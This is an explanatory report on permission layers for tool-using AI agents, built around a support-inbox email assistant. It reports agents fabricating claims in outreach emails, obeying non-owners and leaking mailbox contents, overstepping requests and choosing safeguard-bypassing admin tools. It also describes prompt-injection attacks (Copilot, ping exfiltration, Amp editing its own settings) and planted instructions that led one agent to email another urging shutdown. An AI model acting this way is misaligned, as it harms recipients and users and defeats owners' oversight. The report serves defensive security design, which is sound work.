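# Tool permissions for AI agents: outbound email, platform defaults and scoped access

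## How a tool call becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

Tool permissions control what an AI agent can do beyond generating text. In this report, an agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The model acts through tools, which are functions that read from or act on an outside system. A tool might search a mailbox, open a web page, run a shell command or send a message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. That request can lead to a search, some retrievals and a write to disk, none of which the user specified individually.

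The supply of agent tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to agents through servers. A rising share of those tools take actions.

The running example is an assistant that answers email in a company's support inbox. It can read incoming mail and customer records, and it can call `send_email(to, cc, bcc, subject, body, attachments)`.

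### The path of one email

Suppose a customer named Dana writes to ask where her order is. The program that runs the agent, usually called the host, gives the model the company's standing instructions, Dana's message and a list of tools with descriptions. That list is the first permission layer, or point where a tool call can be allowed or refused. If the host leaves send_email off the list, the model isn't offered that tool, and a properly built host discards any call the model makes to it anyway.

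The model now produces a short piece of structured text that names send_email and gives Dana's address, a subject line and a reply as its arguments. No email has been sent yet. Surapani and colleagues describe this step as "the model proposes", and other software has to decide whether to act on the proposal.

The host first checks the platform setting, a switch in the product the company uses to run the agent. The switch might let the tool run freely, block it, or require a person's consent. The host may then apply a per-call rule, which is ordinary code that checks the call's arguments. The rule could compare the "to" field with the address on the open ticket and refuse any call that fills in the "bcc" field. If the setting or the rule requires approval, the host holds the message until an employee accepts or rejects it.

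The tool's own code runs only after that. It passes the message to the mail provider with a credential, typically a token for the support mailbox, and the provider checks that the token covers sending. The mail system's own rules apply last. The company's outgoing server might cap the number of messages per hour or refuse certain domains, and Dana's server can still reject what arrives. If the message passes every check, Dana gets her reply, the host gives the model a line of text reporting success, and the loop repeats.

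Real products merge some of these layers, reorder them or leave them out. A small company's first agent may well have a tool list, a credential and nothing in between. The layers also differ in what they have to go on:

| Layer | What it can check | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the agent has send_email at all | Where any given message is going |
| Platform setting | Whether the tool runs freely, needs consent or stays off | Usually, the recipient and the text |
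| Per-call rule | Recipients, attachments, length, number of messages | Whether a well-formed reply answers the ticket |
| Approval | The message, as a person reads it | Whatever the approval screen leaves out |
| Credential | The mailbox and the type of action | Which task the message belongs to |
| Mail system's rules | Sender, recipient, volume | Why the agent sent it |

Surapani and colleagues use a slightly different breakdown, with six places where software can intercept a call, and they find a trade-off across them. A check close to the model has a good deal of information about the task, but a call can bypass it by taking another path. Checks close to the mail server are much harder to bypass, but they can often identify only who holds the credential.

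### Intersection along a route, union across routes

A route is one complete way of producing an effect. Email can leave through the provider's programming interface, through a browser logged in to webmail, or from a shell with a command-line mail program. On any single route, a message goes out only if every layer allows it. Write L₁ for the set of messages that the first layer would let through, L₂ for the second, and so on. Then:

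Allowed on a route = L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

Total reach of the agent = route 1 ∪ route 2 ∪ …

Adding a layer to a route can only shrink what passes, or leave it unchanged. Adding a route can only enlarge the total. So a company can tighten one tool for months without reducing what its agent is able to do. In the support inbox:

- Email tool: a per-call rule allows only the address on the open ticket, so this route reaches Dana.
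- Browser: it is logged in to the company's webmail and has no rule, so this route reaches anyone.
- Total reach: Dana ∪ anyone = anyone.

The rule on the email tool still helps by catching ordinary mistakes, where the model calls send_email with the wrong address. It doesn't stop an agent that tries the browser after a refusal, or one that an attacker steers there.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let ping run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and put it inside the name of the server to ping. Looking up that name sent the key to the attacker. They also describe an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, that likewise used no email tool. A malicious GitHub issue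 led the agent to a site where the user was already logged in. The agent copied personal data there and pasted it into a text box on the attacker's page.

A layer's position affects how many of the routes in the union it covers. A per-call rule on send_email covers one route. A rule on the company's outgoing mail server covers both the email tool and the company webmail, because both send through that server, but it doesn't cover web forms or private webmail accounts. The drawback, as listed in the table, is that the server has no information about which ticket the message answers.

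Some email routes are easy to overlook because the agent never sends anything itself. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and if she sends him copies, he has the authority to read it. Similarly, a support assistant with no mail tool may still be able to add notes to a ticket. If the helpdesk software emails every public note to the customer, the assistant can send email by adding one, so a list of its email routes needs to include ticket notes.

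The set arithmetic also treats each call separately. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine alone, but an agent that does both in that order can leak the file. Catching this requires a layer that tracks earlier calls.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Most of the theory behind these layers comes from work on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when nobody is attacking. The support assistant's job is to answer people who have written in, so it needs to send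 email to the address on the ticket. It has no evident need to use bcc or attach files from the finance folder.

For agents, Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which the principle applies: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned to the model, and what any sub-agent inherits. The amount of data returned is easy to neglect. If a lookup for Dana's order also returns forty other customers' records, the reply to Dana can include someone else's details and still pass every recipient check, because the address is correct.

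Fail-safe defaults, another of the eight, means that access is denied unless it meets conditions the designer has listed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because of how mistakes are discovered. If the company keeps an allowlist of recipient domains and forgets one, a customer gets no answer and complains, and somebody fixes the list. If it keeps a blocklist and forgets one, the mail goes out and perhaps nobody ever notices. In a support inbox, however, new customers write daily from domains nobody has seen before, and a fixed allowlist would block replies to most of them. The rule has to take the permitted address from the ticket itself, which still denies access by default but leaves nobody with a list to maintain.

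### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Even a program with modest privileges can use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

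Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. He considered having the compiler check for the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the check whenever a new one appeared.

The support assistant is in much the same position. It has the company's authority to read customer records and send from the support address, and it acts on requests from strangers. Suppose someone asks for the last three invoices on an account that is not theirs. The assistant can fetch the invoices even though the requester has no right to them. If it then emails them, the mail provider receives a valid token from the correct mailbox and has no grounds to refuse. A recipient rule would also allow the message, since the reply goes to the person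 who opened the ticket.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command cp receives two file names as text, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The command cat, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that are already open and needs no other file access. The send_email tool resembles cp because it accepts any address as text. A tool that took only a reply's body, with the host's code filling in the recipient from the ticket, would be closer to cat. It would stop the model from choosing a stranger's address, but the invoice request above would still need a check on which records the writer may see.

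Prompt injection is the easiest way to confuse this kind of deputy. It is text in an email, page or file that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. A message to the support inbox might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the twenty latest tickets to an outside address. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a message like this. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the hidden instructions to find private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link. The data went to the attacker when the user clicked the link, so Copilot did not have to send an email.

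Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, whereas most earlier work treats it as a problem of hostile language. They argue that an attack's severity depends on what the agent has the authority to do at that moment, and little on how sophisticated the text is. A crude injection does more damage through an unrestricted assistant than a sophisticated one does through an assistant that can only answer the open ticket.

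Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to follow instructions in the text they read, so a model can't just ignore them all. Tool documentation, for example, works only because it changes what the agent does. An agent summarizing a bug report may find that the report depends on a second one and sensibly read that too. Whether a change of course is harmful depends on how far it goes and where the text that prompted it came from, and agents have poor information about where text comes from.

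### Instructions and enforcement

The model will usually follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "Only email customers who have contacted us," but it may lose track of the instruction over a long conversation, or an attacker's text may override it. A permission is enforced by code, which can compare the recipient with the ticket and refuse a mismatch however persuasive the incoming email was. Instructions and permissions look alike in a planning document. One way to tell them apart is to assume the model has already written the worst call it could, and then check whether anything still stops the message.

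Developers can train models to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's text outweighs a stranger's. Surapani and colleagues accept that this lowers the rate of unauthorized calls and want it as a first filter, with independent code making the final decision. They argue that a failure rate of a few percent, though tolerable for text quality, is too high for actions nobody can undo, because an attacker can retry. If a model refuses 99% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred malicious emails gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often.

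Code enforces only the rules someone has written down. A rule about recipients won't catch a rude reply or a refund promised in error, so developers still need the prompt to guide tone and judgment. Permissions also don't restrict an agent that can edit them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a Sourcegraph coding agent that could change its own settings file. Injected text could make Amp add malicious commands to the list of commands that ran automatically.

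### Why agents strain older access control

Older systems assume that someone knows what a program is for. In Android, the example Christodorescu and colleagues use, an app's developer picks from a fixed set of permissions, the app does a fixed set of things, and an analyst can inspect its code to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. An agent has no such fixed behavior to inspect, because the user writes a task in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps as it goes.

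Their example is a browser agent asked to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let it open that issue and write in the comment box, but access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the task existed. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The host can wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Or it can adjust the old policy while untrusted text from the web page is still in the context and may influence the result. They consider this an open research problem, and if a language model derives the policy, the model's unreliability affects the policy too.

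Agents are harder to control in a browser because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Send" is the same kind of event as a click on "Next page". Christodorescu and colleagues point to a system called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the web requests those clicks produce, where the two actions can be told apart.

A support inbox is one of the easier cases because its task hardly changes from one message to the next. The company can write most of the policy ahead of time, specifying that the agent can reply to the person who wrote, on the ticket they opened, with no attachments. It can't write a comparable policy for a general assistant whose user types "sort out my travel". Even the inbox has exceptions, such as copying in the courier when a customer's parcel goes missing.

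## What agents have done with unrestricted outbound email

Most of an agent's tools act on things that belong to whoever runs it, but outbound email affects other people. If the support assistant garbles an order record, the company bears the damage and can probably restore the record from a backup. Even the agent in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which deleted hundreds of messages, harmed only the inbox of the Meta researcher who had set it up.

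A tool that edits customer records can reach only the customers in the database, but send_email can reach anyone with an address, including a competitor or a stranger. The company also can't retrieve an email once the recipient's server has accepted it. "Undo" buttons in webmail work by delaying sending for a few seconds. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026), a newspaper article on a consumer assistant, notes that a user can disconnect a service or ask the assistant to delete stored data, but some actions leave the account as soon as the assistant performs them.

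An email also goes out in the account holder's name. If the assistant promises Dana a refund, she will take it as the company's promise, and she may not be able to tell that no employee wrote it. The agent can also send out any data it can read, in the body of an email or as an attachment. A thief who can get instructions in front of the agent could therefore use send_email to steal data. Ordinary mistakes also become worse, such as pasting another customer's details into a reply to Dana.

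Agents can do all this quickly. On the blog AI Weirdness, a writer who gets a lot of unsolicited mail about AI recalls receiving six emails from one agent within a minute. The writer advises running agents in a sandbox, with only commands that are safe to run and files that are safe to destroy. An agent that can email real people is outside the sandbox, even if its developers have carefully locked down everything else.

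### AI Village: an open goal and a Gmail account

The fullest record of agents with free use of email comes from AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025. Sage gave four agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. It has changed the goal many times since, and by December there were ten agents. Each had a Google Workspace account and sent mail by clicking through Gmail in a browser. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said Sage wants to learn how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organizing an event. He said agents need contact with the outside world to do those tasks, which is why they have the accounts (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, 2025).

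The first wave of email came before December. Four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organizers' post about the emails. The post originally read "sent about 300 emails", which is how Willison quotes it. The current text reads "attempted to send" and adds that only a few dozen reached a person, because the models had invented most of the addresses. Nothing else in the setup would have stopped the rest from arriving.

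The emails to charities promoted a tool for checking benefits eligibility, which Claude Opus 4.1 had built when the goal was to reduce global poverty. One charity, Heifer International, answered with two separate rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and suggested using this as social proof. Over the next few dozen emails, the claim became more exaggerated. In one version a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool, and in another Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 repeated the claim of social proof even though its notes contained the rejection as well as the claim.

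The emails to journalists promoted a word puzzle, and they also came to include false claims. Tekofsky found that most of the models began accurately but started making things up after five to ten emails, including testimonials and user numbers. She found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning, though that hardly matters to the recipients. Agents told other charities that Heifer had agreed after it had declined twice.

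GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and OpenAI's o3 sent none. Gemini's emails were all truthful. Because volume varied so much by model, a company that tests an assistant on one model and later switches to another could see its outgoing email multiply, even if nobody changes the assistant's permissions.

### The December goal

On 22 December 2025 Binksmith set the agents a holiday goal of carrying out "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. They had to "get confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count", and he recommended that they pursue many different directions in parallel. The full message, on Sage's goal page *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025), puts no limit on whom the agents could contact or how.

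Asking agents to confirm that a recipient appreciated an email could only work as a safeguard after the fact, because the agent had to send the email first. In practice, the agents confirmed only that their emails had gone out. They followed a procedure called "Law M", which meant looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then finding the email in the Sent folder. GPT-5.2 even put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thank-you note to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers.

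Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative on the goal page, and Sage labels it as possibly inaccurate. According to the narrative, Claude Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day and Claude Opus sent 11. The running total of "acts" had reached 157 by Christmas Day, with one confirmed warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

The agents' own logs, which Willison extracted from the data behind the project's website, are better evidence. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed the language designer Anders Hejlsberg, then Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and then Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, about fifteen minutes apart. It had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the contributor's email. It typed the address, subject and body in three separate sessions, then clicked Send about six minutes after it first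 reported having the address. Until then the message was an unfinished draft in Gmail, and no step in the process showed it to a person.

Pike answered with a furious public post. According to the goal page, the developer Dan Abramov wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to confirm that it had raised the matter with the others. Van Rossum replied, "Stop."

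The narrative seems to give the wrong time for those complaints. It puts both at 18:10 on Christmas Day, which would mean that Claude Opus had read them half an hour before it emailed Pike. But according to the agent's log, the email to van Rossum went out at 18:28 UTC, the time zone the narrative appears to use, so he had probably not complained by 18:10. One agent remarked that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", which suggests that the agents read them the next day.

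Binksmith set that policy on 26 December, when he told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Their goal was still in force, so they started preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after restricting email, he ruled out code submissions and comments on GitHub too.

### Whether a prompt was the right fix

The agents received both rules as text, through a prompt change and chat messages. Binksmith reported that they were "taking it on board". He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time but conceded that Sage should probably have made the change earlier, when the agents began writing to organizations about poverty. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him defending the experiment as a whole, saying it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents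 pursue open-ended goals.

Willison objected to letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He wrote that agents obviously make mistakes, and that the organizers' post about false statements missed his point. He thought a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the sender name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because it led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

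Binksmith's reason and Willison's objection conflict less than they seem to. Organizing an event requires writing to venues, so Sage had grounds for giving its agents some kind of email, but the agents didn't necessarily need to write to strangers unsupervised. An agent could draft the message and wait for someone to approve it, though Sage would then learn less about what agents do when left alone.

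Willison first thought that a prompt was a poor way to enforce the new rule when Sage could disable the accounts. He then noticed that the agents had unrestricted use of a computer, so without an instruction nothing would stop one from opening a browser and registering for free webmail. He is right that removing the account would leave a route open, since an agent's access is the union of its routes, as described in the previous section.

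That route would be much slower, though. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues encouraged their own agents to set up ProtonMail accounts, which took significant human help (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Disabling the Workspace accounts would probably have stopped most of the email even with the browser available, and an instruction could have covered the rest. Code could also have enforced Binksmith's rule on those accounts, because a program can check whether a recipient has ever written in.

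### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

AI Village had no adversary, but Shapira and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to act as adversaries for two weeks in February 2026. The study's six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a shell. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account and took part in group chats on Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

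The team had deliberately lifted OpenClaw's default restrictions, giving the agents unrestricted shell access, no limits on tool use and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The study was also designed to let untrusted people talk to the agents, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, not estimating failure rates, and they didn't document every attempt that failed. Their cases therefore show what can happen under these permissions, but not how often.

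Some email problems arose in ordinary use. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had said when a message counted as finished. Over several days, the owner first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies and finally limited it to unread mail. If an agent with the same problem checked a support inbox every thirty minutes, OpenClaw's default interval for background check-ins, it could send a customer the same reply 48 times in a day.

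The more serious cases involved people who had no right to give the agent orders. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled it, but the agents carried out most requests that didn't look overtly harmful, whoever made them. One researcher, who didn't own the agent called Ash, complained to it on Discord about a lost email, accused it of a privacy breach and told it that time was running out. He then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash gave him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

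A second agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the full emails, it disclosed them without redacting the number or anything else. A third agent, Doug, treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused it, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

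Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to how the agents learn who is in charge. OpenClaw's prompt names an owner, but the model receives the owner's instructions and everyone else's messages as one stream of text and has no reliable way to verify who wrote what. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, where the misused permission is access to a mailbox rather than a billing file.

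The contents of both mailboxes left through Discord, so even a total ban on outgoing email would not have prevented the disclosure. The company with the support inbox faces a similar risk if its assistant also answers questions in a web chat, because anyone who can use the chat may be able to get the mail by asking for it.

### Borrowed names and planted instructions

The researchers also tried to deceive Ash by changing a Discord display name to its owner's. Ash caught this in a channel where it had already been talking with the impersonator, because it checked the user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no earlier conversation to compare.

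After the two weeks were over, a researcher used this method to pose as the owner and falsely tell Ash that a named individual was trying to harm him and all Jews, and that it should notify all of his email contacts. Ash emailed its full mailing list and some people beyond it. Within minutes, study participants were asking her about the message. Ash also tried to post the claim on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension. The incident involved three of the four dangers of sending, all except data theft: a defamatory claim went to a wide audience, nobody could recall it, and it came from the agent of an owner who knew nothing about it.

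In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The link led to a web page that the researcher could edit at any time, and the researcher soon added "holidays", each with its own rules. On one holiday, Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission. On another, it was supposed to try to make other agents shut down, and it sent six manipulative emails to an agent called Flux.

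Ash refused to act on the holidays about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes using Ash's own objections, and Ash eventually complied in every case. This illustrates Surapani and colleagues' worry about attackers who can retry. Each refusal also gave the attacker information to use in the next attempt.

The agents did turn down other requests. Ash would not forge the sender address on an email, even when the researcher called the forgery an experiment or a harmless exercise. Doug and another agent, Mira, rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the researcher had said was compromised.

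In this handful of cases, the agents seemed better at refusing requests that looked like a familiar kind of wrongdoing, such as forgery, than requests that looked like office work. An attacker who wants the contents of a support inbox therefore has good reason to present the request as a routine task, such as compiling a spreadsheet.

### Instinct: a message before the user had seen it

Instinct is a commercial assistant that people use by text message and phone call and can connect to their email and calendar. International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* names its operator as Spear Street Technology. In August 2026, while the product was still invitation-only, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without showing it to her first. The message was unremarkable, but she had expected the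 assistant to check with her before sending it, and she disconnected her mailbox. TechCrunch reported her account, and Al Bayan relays the details.

The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that Instinct sent "emails" and kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which also draws on TechCrunch, describes only one user and one email. A model generated the text of the OECD entry, and the OECD asks readers not to report it as an official view. The entry classes the event as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had yet documented any actual harm.

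The claim about revoked access seems to go back to another user, Claire Vo. She disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. When she asked how, the assistant said it had kept earlier messages to search later. A model's explanation of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this one is correct, Instinct had lost access to new mail and was using old copies. Revoking a credential stops further calls to the mailbox but doesn't take back what the agent has already read, just as disconnecting the mailbox didn't take back Stanton's email.

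Instinct also booked a table with a $200 cancellation fee when the investor Jason Yeh had only asked it to find open dinner reservations. Yeh and Stanton had both expected to make the final decision themselves. It isn't clear from the reporting whether Stanton's email was sent because of a bug, a permissive default or a loose reading of the request, so "faulty product" is the best available label, though a tentative one.

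### One rule applied to every cause

The cause of each case matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Suppose the operators had adopted the rule Binksmith settled on, that the agent may email only people who have written first, and had enforced it in code on the agent's mail account:

| Cause | What the agent did | Would the rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | AI Village agents thanked or pitched to strangers | Yes, unless they opened another webmail account |
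| Vague goal | An OpenClaw agent kept answering the same emails | No, because the recipients had written first |
| Mistaken authority | Ash and Jarvis gave mailbox contents to a non-owner | No, because the data left through Discord |
| Faulty product | Instinct sent an email before its user saw it | Only if the recipient had never written to her |
| Attacker | Ash sent a false alarm to its mailing list | Only for contacts who had never written to Ash |
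| Attacker | Ash sent manipulative emails to Flux | Only if Flux had never written to Ash |

The rule works well for email to strangers, which accounted for most of the AI Village problem. It works much less well for the false alarm, because a mailing list consists largely of people the agent already corresponds with. A sending limit would have helped more in that case by stopping the message after the first few recipients.

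The line between mistaken authority and attack is partly a matter of judgment. The same researcher got the emails out of both Ash and Jarvis. He was testing the agents too, and he made up a project to explain his request to Jarvis, but he never pretended to be the owner. Code that compared the requester's user ID with the owner's could have refused him. The same check would have caught the false owner in the private channel, since changing a display name doesn't change the ID. It would not have caught the holidays planted in Ash's constitution if the owner had told Ash to consult it, because the order would have come from the owner's ID even though the document was corrupt.

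## Which tools the agent is offered

Binksmith's rule covered how the AI Village agents should use email accounts they already had. A company setting up a new agent can act earlier, by choosing which tools to offer the model. This takes less work than writing rules about recipients or reviewing individual messages, and for many tasks it removes the dangerous action altogether.

### How the list reaches the model

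The host gives the model a list of tools, each defined by a name, a short plain-language description, and the parameters it accepts. A developer can write these definitions by hand, one at a time. With MCP, the host connects to a server and requests its list of tools, all of which become available to the model unless someone filters the list.

Connecting an agent to one MCP server can give it dozens of tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of GitHub's server. A user who connects it with a broad, older-style access token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can write. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two of those tools, both read-only.

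MCP servers for email also bundle several tools together. The official server for Postmark, an email delivery service, lets an assistant send email, use templates and track campaigns, according to The Hacker News (2025). A company that connects it only to answer Dana gets the other functions as well, and an update can add more. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the host should keep a list of the tools it offers and drop everything else, so that a new function stays off until somebody adds it.

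Eight of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, limited which tools their agents could access and how the agents could use them. Nine controlled access to both data and tools. The two groups may overlap, and other participants may have done the same without mentioning it, so it's hard to say how many developers restrict their agents' tools.

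### Splitting the mail tool

People often hand over email access as a single block. *Agentic Email* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes agents that read everything in a user's account, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others on their own. A developer can separate these powers into different tools, and the support assistant doesn't need all of them:

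| Function | What it allows | Does the support assistant need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding messages anywhere in the mailbox | Only among the same customer's earlier messages |
| Read | Seeing the full text of a message | Yes, for the open ticket |
| Draft | Writing a message that stays in the mailbox | Yes |
| Send | Delivering a new message to any address | Only as a reply to the person on the ticket |
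| Forward | Passing on an existing message and its attachments | No, an employee can contact the courier about a lost parcel |
| Delete | Removing messages | No |

Giving the agent a search tool is riskier than it looks, because a support mailbox contains other customers' emails and search results usually show a line or two of each. An injected instruction could make the assistant search for "invoice" or "password" and put the results in its reply. A tool that takes a ticket number and returns that customer's history doesn't let the model choose search terms.

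When the company removes a tool, it also has to consider what the remaining tools can do together. Removing "forward" achieves little if "send" accepts any address, because the model can read a message and paste its text into a new one. A function that creates mailbox rules could forward or delete mail even if the agent is offered neither of those tools.

A host can offer some actions and withhold others only if the software defines them as separate tools. Some developers instead write one large tool, such as manage_email(action, ...), where "read" and "delete" are values of the first argument. The tool list has a single entry for it, so the host can only offer all of it or none of it. Allowing "read" while blocking "delete" then requires a rule that checks each call.

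For the support inbox, this leaves perhaps four tools: one to read the ticket, one to look up the customer's earlier messages, one to draft a reply, and one to send a reply to whoever opened the ticket. If an employee sends every message, the assistant doesn't need the tool for sending.

### Excessive agency

The security nonprofit OWASP, best known for its lists of common software flaws, uses the term "excessive agency" when an application gives a model more power than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whether that output results from a model error or an attack.

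OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, often in combination. Functionality is excessive when a tool can do more than the task requires, such as a document reader that can also modify and delete files, or when a plugin that developers tried out is still available because they forgot to remove it. Permissions are excessive when a tool has too much access to other systems, as when a tool meant only to read a database logs in with an account that can also change it. Autonomy is excessive when the application takes high-impact actions without requiring anyone to confirm them.

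OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarizes incoming email. Its developer chose a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP lists three ways to avoid this: using a plugin that can only read, logging in to the mail service with a read-only credential, or requiring the user to review each draft and press "send". Limiting how fast the assistant can send messages would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

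The summarizer never needs to send anything, so the first two fixes don't interfere with its work. Either one would stop the support assistant from working, because it does need to send email, and reviewing every message would use up much of the time the company hoped to save. But the company can still reduce the assistant's functionality by replacing send_email with the reply-only tool described earlier. OWASP similarly recommends using a tool that only writes files instead of a general shell.

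Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' views of the threat, so the rise is better evidence of concern than of an increase in incidents.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Even a short list can include two tools that do the same job with different amounts of power. If the support assistant can correct a delivery address either through the order form or by writing directly to the database, the company would want it to use the form. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the less powerful tool in such cases.

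They built 544 scenarios in eight fields, including education, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario had one task and six tools, three of them ordinary and three with more power than the task required. Any of the six could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a more powerful one. Two language models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then audited the scenarios.

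The agent had five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call to it would succeed. The powerful tools worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

In one scenario, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B called an ordinary enrollment tool and received an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which bypassed the normal checks and enrolled her, although two other ordinary tools were available.

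Six of the eleven models in the main comparison chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate also varied with the type of excess power the tool offered. Qwen3-8B chose the over-privileged tool in 87.1% of scenarios where that tool bypassed safeguards, but in only 37.4% of those where it affected more people or records than necessary.

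Failed calls had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, also ran the scenarios without errors. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of them, compared with an over-privileged rate of 56.6% when the errors were present. A company that tests its assistant only while every system is working could therefore get a misleadingly good result. For example, if the helpdesk's reply function went down briefly, the assistant might switch to a general mail tool that nobody remembered to remove.

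### Instructions against further training

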